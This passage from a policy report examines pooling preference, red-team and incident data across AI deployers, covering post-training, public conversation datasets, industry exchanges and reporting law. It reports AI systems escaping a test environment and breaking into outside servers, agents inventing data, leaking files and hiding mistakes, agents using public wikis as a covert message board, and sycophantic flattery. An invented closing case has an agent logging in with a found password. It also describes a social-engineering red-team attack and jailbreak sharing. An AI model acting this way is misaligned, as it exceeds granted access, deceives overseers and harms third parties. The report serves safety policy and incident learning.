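# Pooling preference, red-team and incident data from many AI deployers for safer post-training

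## What data would be pooled, and who holds it now?

Some companies keep a large language model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others release an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set by training, also called weights) anyone can download, run and alter. The organisation that trains and releases an open-weight model, its developer, is often separate from the deployers, the organisations that run it for users. A hospital group, a bank and a start-up selling a tutoring app may all run the same model. Each gathers some evidence of which answers users liked, which attacks got past the model's refusals and which conversations ended in harm. A pool is any arrangement that lets people analyse or train on several deployers' data together, wherever the data are stored. Whether a pool could make the models safer depends first on what the records contain and which stages of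 a model's development they could affect.

### How post-training works

A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The pretrained model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including its refusals and tone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the recipe that was standard when ChatGPT appeared, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as the main example.

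The developer first trains the pretrained model on roughly 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people. The model then produces alternative answers to a large set of prompts (33,000 in InstructGPT), and annotators mark which answer is better. They compare answers because most people can pick the better of two, but nobody can write down a formula for a good one. These judgements, like ratings of single answers, are called preference data. The developer uses them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the language model answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score well.

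To get from choices to scores, the reward model relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that an annotator chooses a is about 0.73. A gap of 2 raises this to about 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator chose a and 1.31 if the annotator chose b, so less probable choices move the scores more.

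Only the gap between scores matters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course. A score of 2 from one deployer's reward model therefore can't be compared with a score of 2 from another's, so it would be better to pool the comparisons than the scores.

A reward model is only an approximation, so a language model trained solely to maximise its scores will learn to give answers that score well but read badly. Developers using reinforcement learning therefore maximise the average score minus a penalty, β × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of its starting point and β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the reward model and trains the language model directly on the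 comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO is far simpler to run, although Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still works better.

Post-training recipes have since grown more complex. Tülu 3, which is fully documented, uses about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model at the end. Kimi K3 has nine such specialists, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten. Preference data is now one of many inputs, but it still matters most where no program can check the answer. This includes much of safety, because deciding whether a refusal was sensible or overcautious takes judgement.

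### What the records look like

A preference record consists of a prompt, two answers and an annotator's choice between them. In an example from Lambert's lecture, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer says that molecules in the air scatter short wavelengths, the other says roughly that it is just physics, and the annotator picks the first. Some collections also include a reason for the choice. In the data behind *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), annotators explained each label in a sentence or two, around 270 characters.

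Most deployers have few paired comparisons of answers, but they can collect many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers. Lambert's *Lecture 8* treats such a rating as the smallest useful signal of direction. Some methods can train on these ratings without a matching second answer, but a rating gives much less information than a comparison, because a user who clicks thumbs down may have disliked the tone, the facts, or the refusal.

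Red-team data are records of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, with the results. For example, a bank might test the assistant on its website by having a tester pose as an internal auditor, spend four messages making the role believable, and then ask for another customer's account details. The transcript contains the whole exchange. To be useful to anyone else, the record also needs the exact model version, the bank's hidden instructions to the model, the type of attack, and a verdict on whether it worked.

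An incident report records harm, or a near miss, caused by a deployed system. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by going back to the previous version. A usable report would include the system, its version, the date, who noticed the problem, what happened, what the operator did and, where possible, the conversation in which the harm arose.

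| | Preference data | Red-team data | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Tens of thousands to about a million comparisons for one model; user ratings pile up with use | Smaller where people do the attacking; automated attacks can add many more | Smallest; someone has to notice the harm and write it up |
| Main sensitivity | Personal details in users' prompts | Working attacks and the harmful text they produced | The identity of the person harmed; the deployer's reputation and legal exposure |
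| Producers | Paid annotators and ordinary users | Hired testers, outside researchers, attack software | Users, deployers' staff, journalists |
| Main use | Training | Testing, and later training | Monitoring, and later new tests |

The distinctions in the last row are not strict. For example, a developer can turn a cluster of incidents in which a model flattered distressed users into a set of test prompts, then use the answers that fail the test as the rejected halves of new preference pairs. Incident reports are few, but they can in this way influence how a developer uses much larger stores of data.

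The small number of recorded incidents also partly reflects who is looking for them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, collects practitioners' views from three workshops. Some complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the press happens to cover. The NIST report also warns that the timestamps and details in an incident report may let a third party identify the user, even without a name.

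### Why open weights scatter the evidence

A company that serves a model only from its own machines receives all the ratings, attacks and complaints itself, and can apply a remedy directly. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company. OpenAI could withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update, but it cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from the Hugging Face repository at the time of writing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights have "no undo button". A hosting site can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but existing copies keep working.

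The developer also cannot observe how others deploy a downloaded model, spot patterns of abuse, or trace a particular misuse to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework partly reflects a developer's view, since the Chinese company Z.AI produced it jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI. A developer that also sells access through its own servers can observe those customers, but they may not resemble the people who use downloaded copies. It depends on deployers for information about the rest. According to an earlier transparency survey quoted by Rao and colleagues, a developer does not know how its model is being used unless a deployer monitors use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on.

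Each deployer sees only its own users. Deployers often choose open weights to keep their data in-house. A hospital, for example, can run a model locally so that patient records stay on its premises. Deployers value this control and will not readily give it up, but it also leaves the evidence scattered among them.

A large share of applications run on a handful of base models, and Tse and colleagues warn that an unresolved flaw in one of these models can produce correlated failures across all the products built on it. This is the best reason to look at deployers' records together. If a failure occurs once in 50,000 conversations, a deployer that handles 10,000 conversations a month would see it about once in five months and might well take it for a fluke. Twenty such deployers would together see about four cases a month, enough for somebody to notice what the cases have in common.

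The arithmetic assumes that all twenty run much the same model, and they may not. Deployers fine-tune their copies (train them further on their own data), write different instructions for them and update them at different times. These differences matter for preference data because, as Lambert stresses, comparisons work best when they are "on-policy", meaning that the answers compared came from the model in training or a closely related one. In research he cites, such data mattered more for effective training than popular datasets that mix answers from many models. A pool built around one model family therefore has an advantage over a general one. Red-team prompts are easier to reuse across models, because a tester can run the same attack on any model and record what happens.

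### From pooled evidence to a safer running system

Pooled data protects people only once it is used to change a system they use. The improvements reach the most deployers when the developer trains the next release on the data. The effects of safety training are stored in the model's weights, so every deployer who downloads the new version gets them without further effort. But developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update, whereas hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to everyone at once, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A deployer that has spent months adapting one version may be slow to start again with the next.

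A deployer can also fine-tune its own copy of a model on pooled data without waiting for the developer. Fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes considerable hardware and expertise, which many small organisations lack. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training, so a deployer might unintentionally make a model less safe while adapting it to write better insurance letters. Even if nobody trained on the pooled red-team prompts, deployers could use them to check whether the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests.

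A safety filter, or guard model, screens users' prompts for malicious intent and checks the answers before they go out, without changing the main model. Because it reads text and needs no access to the weights, deployers with different models could share one, and they could train it on new kinds of attack without retraining the main model. This makes it perhaps the most natural use for pooled red-team data. However, anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off. Tse and colleagues still see value in filters for preventing accidental misuse, deterring unsophisticated attackers and giving deployers a base to build on.

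None of these routes affects people who want an unsafe model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Pooling can help only deployers who want their systems to behave better but lack the evidence to improve them.

### Scarce human data, plentiful AI feedback

Very little of the relevant human judgement is public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, though his *Lecture 8* says "very few" do. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documentation of six model families, including the open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found that recent releases do not disclose how their developers collected human feedback. A deployer that downloads a post-trained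 model usually receives none of the human judgements used to train it.

Cost explains much of this. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The vendor delivers weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard much of the early material. The data may go stale before a team without a working training pipeline can use it. Vendors have more demand than they can meet and favour large or famous customers. Their standard terms often forbid buyers from publishing the data. Companies that hold good human data also tend to see it as a competitive advantage, which gives them another reason not to share it.

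Many teams therefore use another AI model to make the judgements. They give a strong model a prompt and two answers, often with a written principle to apply, and record its choice in place of a human annotator's. The rest of post-training can stay the same. Anthropic introduced the practice on a large scale under the name Constitutional AI. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at $1 to more than $10, and that of an AI judgement at under a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost between $100,000 and over $1 million with human annotators, and less than $1,000 with an AI model. Academic studies find that models trained on AI labels perform comparably to those trained on human labels, and Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first.

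Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) reviews research showing that AI judges favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers from their own model family. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared AI and human judges on long answers and found that their patterns of preference differed substantially, and that the differences varied with the data.

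Random errors tend to cancel out as a pool grows, so noisy human judgements from many deployers can combine into a clear signal, but shared biases remain. If every label comes from a judge that favours long answers, ten times as many labels will only reinforce that preference. Human raters also share biases, such as favouring flattery and long answers, and a pool of user ratings would inherit them. But users already supply these ratings in ordinary use, so deployers do not need to pay for an annotation contract.

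## Which collections of conversations and preferences are already shared?

Researchers have been trying to publish users' conversations and ratings since at least 2023. Most had no popular product of their own, so to collect conversations they asked for volunteers, paid annotators, or offered free use of an expensive model. These choices still affect what the records contain and who can use them.

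### ShareLM's plugin and merged collection

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a merged collection of public datasets and a browser plugin that adds new conversations to it. The datasets include WildChat and Chatbot Arena, both described below, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers compared answers. The collection also includes PRISM, which holds the conversations and preferences of people born in 75 countries who talked to 21 models. Counting the plugin's contributions, the collection held over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models.

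ShareLM puts all of these into one record format. Every record has an identifier, the text of the conversation and the name of the dataset it came from. The model's name, an anonymised user identifier and the time are included only if available. Two more fields hold details about the user, such as location, and about the conversation, such as its language and any feedback. Many of these fields may be empty because the original collectors didn't record the information. Each part keeps its own licence, and anyone who wants the WildChat or Arena portions must first accept their conditions.

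The plugin works in Chrome. A volunteer accepts the terms of use and receives a random identifier without registering. On supported chat pages, which include ChatGPT and two common interfaces for open models, the plugin copies the messages and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings into a database on the volunteer's computer. A banner shows that recording is on and has a button to pause it.

The conversations stay on that computer for 24 hours, during which the volunteer can reread them, rate them and delete any that should stay private. The plugin then uploads the rest to a server, where a script strips out names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details. The team checks each batch by hand before publishing it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that nobody should assume the text is fully anonymous, and that people may already have downloaded a conversation by the time its author asks for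 its removal. Deployers could use the same delay to let users withdraw a conversation before it is uploaded.

Very few people use the plugin. ExtScope's *ShareLM* page showed 35 users in June 2026, three fewer than a month before. Even if each of them held ten conversations a day, the plugin would gather only about 10,500 a month, roughly as many as one small deployer handles. Difficulty of use is probably not the main obstacle, since ten participants in a study rated the plugin's installation 4.8 out of 5 on average. ShareGPT, an earlier plugin for ChatGPT alone, collected over 400,000 conversations, of which 90,000 became a public dataset before the service closed its interface.

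Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that it would be easier for the organisation serving a model to collect the conversations, because users would not have to install anything. The plugin's advantage is that it works across different companies' platforms.

### Free access in exchange for data

*WildChat* (2024) offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their transcripts collected. The first release held a million conversations. A later one, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes collection as ongoing. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), the records include timestamps and each user's scrambled IP address, country and state. They do not include ratings.

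WildChat's size is somewhat misleading. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with the 3.2 million conversations in the public version. Removing duplicates and everything already in the first release left about a million in English, and a filter for repeated phrases cut these to 247,830. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* traces later surges in the data to people who sent many prompts from identical templates, for jobs such as translation. Free access evidently attracts bulk users as well as people who want to chat.

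WildChat's public version leaves out 1.54 million conversations marked as toxic, which is a bigger loss for safety work. A separate full version includes them. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, account for 90% of the public conversations. The operator of an open-weight model can learn from WildChat what people ask for, but very little about how its own model fails.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and pick a winner, declare a tie or mark both as bad. LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, released about 140,000 of these conversations from April to July 2025. Each record includes the two models' names, the vote, the full conversation and tags for topics such as mathematics.

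The records also include each vote's position in the visitor's session. After a vote, the site draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. About 30% of the votes came after the first in a session, so the models were often continuing a conversation that a rival had begun. Google's Gemini models did noticeably worse in later rounds, but the drop was much smaller when the earlier answer also came from a Gemini model. Without the session fields, an analyst could easily mistake the drop for a general weakness in long conversations.

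Arena publishes only a fraction of its data. It gives conversation data to developers who test unreleased models on the site, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy. These developers can therefore see data that other researchers cannot.

The French government runs a similar arena, compar:IA, mainly to gather preferences in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that by February 2026 the arena had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, and offered 104 models, 75 of them open. Visitors tick a consent box and need no account. Before publication, a language model screens every conversation for personal data, and the team drops the whole conversation if it finds any, which removes about 5% of them.

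The compar:IA collection has an open licence, but users may not train on all of it. They may use answers from proprietary models, and from some open-weight ones, only for analysis and evaluation. A pool of deployers' records would have the same problem whenever an answer came from a model whose terms restrict training.

### Volunteers, annotators and shared links

OpenAssistant recruited more than 13,000 volunteers, who wrote both the prompts and the assistant's answers and then ranked the answers. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that the project collected about 66,000 conversations and stopped in April 2023. The data was useful for teaching a model the basic skill of answering questions, but it contains no model failures because people wrote the answers. ShareLM excludes it because the conversations are between humans.

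For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), paid annotators made over 40,000 comparisons of model answers on general questions, science, programming and tasks in several languages. They recorded how strongly they preferred an answer and explained why in writing. Lambert considers the HelpSteer series the largest recent human preference data released for models. The judgements in HelpSteer3-Preference are cleaner than those from an arena, but the annotators were doing assigned work, so the dataset contains little information about what users encounter in a deployed product.

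Researchers also collect conversations that people publish through the "share" buttons in commercial chatbots. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 of these from five platforms. An extension called *sharetrawl* had reached 244,484 conversations from nine platforms by September 2026 and adds more every week. Its maintainers say other public collections lag live use by six to twelve months. They deliberately keep harmful output, and AI judges flagged about 6% of the conversations as harmful. People tend to share what is funny, impressive or outrageous, so that figure can't be used to estimate how often chatbots misbehave.

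| Collection | Size | Models | Recorded besides the text | Access | Still growing in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareLM | Over 2.3 million conversations | Over 40 | Source; model, user, time and feedback where available | Each part keeps its own terms | Plugin available, few users |
| WildChat-4.8M | 3.2 million public conversations | OpenAI's GPT models | Time, scrambled address, country and state | ODC-By licence | Collection reported as ongoing; release ends July 2025 |
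| Arena, July 2025 release | About 140,000 conversations | 53 | Vote, place in session, topic tags | CC-BY-4.0 licence | Arena still collects and releases part |
| compar:IA, July 2026 release | 641,277 turns, about 208,000 reactions | At least 119 | Vote and its timing, topic | Open licence, access on request, some limits on training | Yes |
| OpenAssistant | About 66,000 conversations | None; people wrote the answers | Rankings and quality ratings | Apache 2.0 licence | No |
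| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 40,000 comparisons | Various | Strength of preference, written reasons | CC-BY-4.0 licence | No, a fixed release |

### What a record would need for safety work

Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss the dose of a medicine and the user clicks thumbs down. If the chatbot belongs to a bank that has told the model to discuss only banking, the refusal was correct. If it belongs to a service for nurses, the refusal was probably a mistake. The user's prompt, the answer and the rating could be identical in both cases. The difference is in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that each deployer gives the model. A developer who trained on both records without their system prompts would be training the model on contradictory evidence.

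The existing collections handle system prompts badly. ShareLM's unified format has no dedicated field for them, and Arena's published list of key fields doesn't include one. On compar:IA, open-weight models at first ran with no system prompt, while proprietary ones typically came with default instructions. Termignon and colleagues have since made the policy more consistent, but they warn that the older data may reflect this difference.

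The exact model version is often missing too. The ShareLM plugin infers the model from the web page's address. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) selected ShareLM conversations with leading commercial models by addresses such as chatgpt.com, which identify the service but not which of its models answered. An open-weight model needs an even fuller description, including any fine-tuning and quantisation (storing the parameters at lower precision to save memory). Termignon and colleagues note that some companies that run models for compar:IA may quantise them without saying so. A deployer with its own servers would know whether its models were quantised, so its records could be better than an arena's in this respect.

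Safeguard settings also matter, because if a separate filter blocks an answer, the log may contain a refusal that the main model never wrote. Training the main model on a complaint about that refusal would not fix the filter. ShareLM's general metadata field could hold these settings, but deployers would first have to agree on how to describe them.

A stated reason makes a thumbs down less ambiguous. On compar:IA, voters can add labels such as "complete", "superficial" or "incorrect". But voters may not know what influenced them. In 2026 compar:IA began to answer some repeated prompts, chosen at random, with a stored earlier answer that appeared all at once. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared votes on 265 texts that had been shown to visitors both gradually and all at once. The texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared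 at once. Voters also labelled the same texts incorrect more often when they appeared at once. A deployer that stores answers to save money could therefore contribute ratings that make its model look worse than it is, unless the record includes how each answer was displayed.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from compar:IA and found that 11% of the conversations had continued after the vote, so the records included text the voter had not seen when voting. They could exclude this text only because compar:IA records the turn at which each vote took place.

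Finally, each record should keep the name of its source after merging, as ShareLM's records do. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to guess which of seven datasets a conversation came from. The classifier saw only the user's words, with telltale markers removed. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% by chance. When they matched pairs of datasets on topic, task and length, the classifier could still tell them apart 75% to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. Users of different services evidently differ in ways that topic labels miss.

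Deployers need to agree on a common format before they collect data, because differences are hard to fix later. For example, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) left ShareChat's 911 Claude conversations out of a joint analysis because their format was incompatible with the other four platforms' data, even though one team had collected the data from all five platforms.

### No live pool of independent deployers

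No group of independent deployers appears to be pooling live user feedback in 2026. Companies might have private arrangements, but none of the public collections works this way. ShareLM merges datasets that others have already published. Arena tests models from many developers, but it collects votes from visitors to its own site, not from the developers' customers.

The nearest example of such pooling is the expansion abroad of the French project compar:IA. Its entry in the registry of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open public technology, lists deployments under way in Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania. DataEthics.eu reports that the Danish version is already running with 35 models and support from the country's digital agency. Because all four countries use the same software, their records should be compatible from the start. For now the expansion relies on bilateral agreements.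 The French team hopes to turn it into a shared European resource, but its joint governance "remains to be defined", according to compar:IA's website.

Even a successful European arena would miss much of what commercial deployers see, such as the questions a hospital or law firm already receives every day through its own model. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that people hesitate to enter confidential or work-related questions on a site that may publish them, which leaves law, healthcare and company decisions thinly covered. They suggest specialised arenas for these fields, with selected participants, explicit consent and stricter access.

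## How are red-team findings and incident reports shared today?

Some of the largest developers have shared attacks on their models with each other since 2025, and a draft scheme published in August 2026 would let deployers exchange incident records too. Some governments now require reports of the most serious harms. No group of deployers yet pools live user feedback.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, separates three activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing two-way exchange. Incident reporting is formal notice to a public authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and repairing the system, done mainly by the affected company. Existing guidance for incident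 response includes a framework that the standards consortium OASIS Open announced in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025).

A badly designed reporting rule can discourage sharing. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies would tell each other about fewer near misses if doing so triggered a duty to tell a regulator. The Forum's members would have to obey such rules, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow, but the effect is plausible.

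### The Frontier Model Forum's closed exchange

In March 2025 the Forum's member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum names six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, the agreement covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data
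- threats, meaning information about who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members have exchanged all of these, and mentions repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve good or bad ends. It says that shared information has made members' models safer, but neither the update nor the later brief names a model that changed. Neither gives any numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether members exchanged dozens of attacks or many thousands.

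The agreement limits how recipients may use the information. They may use it to build safety tests, improve safeguards, plan for incidents, and generate synthetic data for fine-tuning a model to close known safety gaps. The last use makes the Forum's exchange the closest existing thing to a pool of red-team data for post-training.

Deployers do not take part in the Forum's sharing. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so a hospital or bank that runs a downloaded model would still be excluded. Such deployers might benefit indirectly, since Google and OpenAI also release open-weight models and could apply what they learn to the next version. But a deployer that discovers a failure in one of those models cannot report it through the Forum, and the Chinese developers of the open-weight Kimi and Qwen models cannot share their findings there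 either.

Independent researchers have a similar problem. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that people who find flaws in AI systems lack legal protection and a responsible way to report them. It proposes a standard flaw report and a central organisation to sort the reports and send them to everyone affected.

### SAFE, a draft scheme open to deployers

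In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). OpenAI did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face told it several weeks later, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026).

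Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance between the two disclosures. On 4 August the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for learning from incidents and near misses, modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system.

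The draft invites deployers, along with model developers, business customers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that provide hosting, cloud services or tools. Government agencies could take part as observers without control, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

Members would report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Operators would have to report these events even if the agent mistook a live system for a simulation. Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects these to be the most valuable reports,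 because nobody otherwise hears about an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails.

After an incident, alliance members would preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, its permissions and any human approvals, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation*. They would also preserve configurations and the versions of the model and its safeguards, which public collections of conversations often omit. Any fixed list has gaps, and the technology company TinyFish points out in *what the evidence list actually defines* that the required evidence also determines which events an institution can recognise as incidents.

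Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. Customers would hear of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days, where security, legal and investigative limits allow, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

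Reviewers would examine the whole system, including its tools, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. They would ask, among other things, whether a cloud, data or tool provider had undermined a control that everyone assumed was working. This should keep people from blaming the model for every failure. In the Anthropic case, for example, post-training could not have corrected the configuration error, although it might have changed what the models did once they were online.

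SAFE could then publish reusable tests, detection rules, machine-readable policies, reference configurations and guidance on responding to incidents. For unintended access to real systems, the draft suggests blocking an agent's network access by default and stopping the agent automatically when the limits of its task are unclear. The draft does not list training data among SAFE's outputs, so a developer would have to make its own from the tests and reports.

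Nvidia handed the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, on 2 September 2026 so that no single supplier would control it. After the move, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and the exchange does not appear to have started taking reports.

More than 120 organisations had joined the alliance by August. They include developers of open-weight models such as Mistral and Nvidia, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the decision to concern about people turning open-weight models into weapons, according to The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*. All three companies do back Akrites, a scheme also under the Linux Foundation that coordinates repairs to vulnerable open-source software,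 as Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* notes. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, so they could carry lessons between them if the Forum's confidentiality terms allow it.

Both exchanges focus on security and large-scale danger. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users excessively. That failure fits poorly into the Forum's three categories and would not trigger a SAFE report. It lay in the model's tone and judgement, which post-training shapes directly. Thousands of deployers could encounter something similar, and they would have nowhere to compare cases.

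### Public databases and a planned US centre

Public databases accept a wider range of harms. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news articles. Both rely heavily on press coverage. A news story may include who was harmed and which product was involved, but it rarely includes the conversation, the system prompt or the model version, so developers usually cannot reproduce the failure.

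Developers can fill some of this gap by publishing their own incidents. Wheatley reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, along with a new framework for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from human intentions). OpenAI's agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes. All six incidents occurred while the systems were still in development, so none of this evidence comes from deployers.

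The US government plans an information sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC). Existing centres circulate warnings within one sector, such as water or finance. The new one would cover AI threats across sectors, and AI companies would probably use it to exchange information and brief the government, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that a draft memo was going through government and that the centre had no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials also wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups.

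By November attention had moved to a White House task force on AI. CISA was absent from public discussion of the task force, and experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). On 12 November the task force discussed standards for developers' incident reports and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, but it adopted no rule (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is due to lapse on 11 December 2026.

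### What the law requires

Few legal reporting duties apply to ordinary deployers yet. For the European Union, the table follows *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026).

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems | Provider to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | Not yet in application |
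| EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems | Deployer to the provider first, then to the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately | Applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | In application |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In effect since January 2026 |
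| Secure AI Development Act, a US Senate bill | Any organisation to NIST, voluntarily | None | Pending |

The EU's reporting duties apply to "serious incidents", which are events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's threshold is also high and mostly concerns catastrophic risks and injuries.

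Many informative failures fall below these thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. Hennis concludes that the AI Act would not have required a report, because nobody suffered serious harm. This is a consultant's reading, not a regulator's ruling, but it appears sound.

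Open-weight models complicate the EU's reporting chain further. A hospital that builds a high-risk system on downloaded weights and puts it into service under its own name would often count as the system's provider. It would then report failures to the national authority, and the model's developer might never hear about them. A pool could pass such cases on to the developer.

The pending US bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, comes closer to a pool. Senator Mark Warner introduced it in July. It would have NIST set up a channel for voluntary reports and a public database within a year of enactment. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics could contribute. An event would qualify if it materially increased the risk of harm, so near misses could count. NIST would link reports of the same incident under one identifier, anonymise those affected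 unless they consented to be named, and consult the system's developer or provider before publishing a safety incident.

### One incident, from log to training example

An invented case illustrates how an incident might become useful to other deployers. A property manager runs an open-weight model as an agent that reads tenants' emails and books repairs. An employee asks it to find out why a plumber's invoice hasn't arrived and to "sort it out today". The agent finds a password for the plumber's billing system in a shared folder, where a former colleague had left it. It logs in, downloads the invoice and reports that the job is done. Two days later the plumber notices the login and complains.

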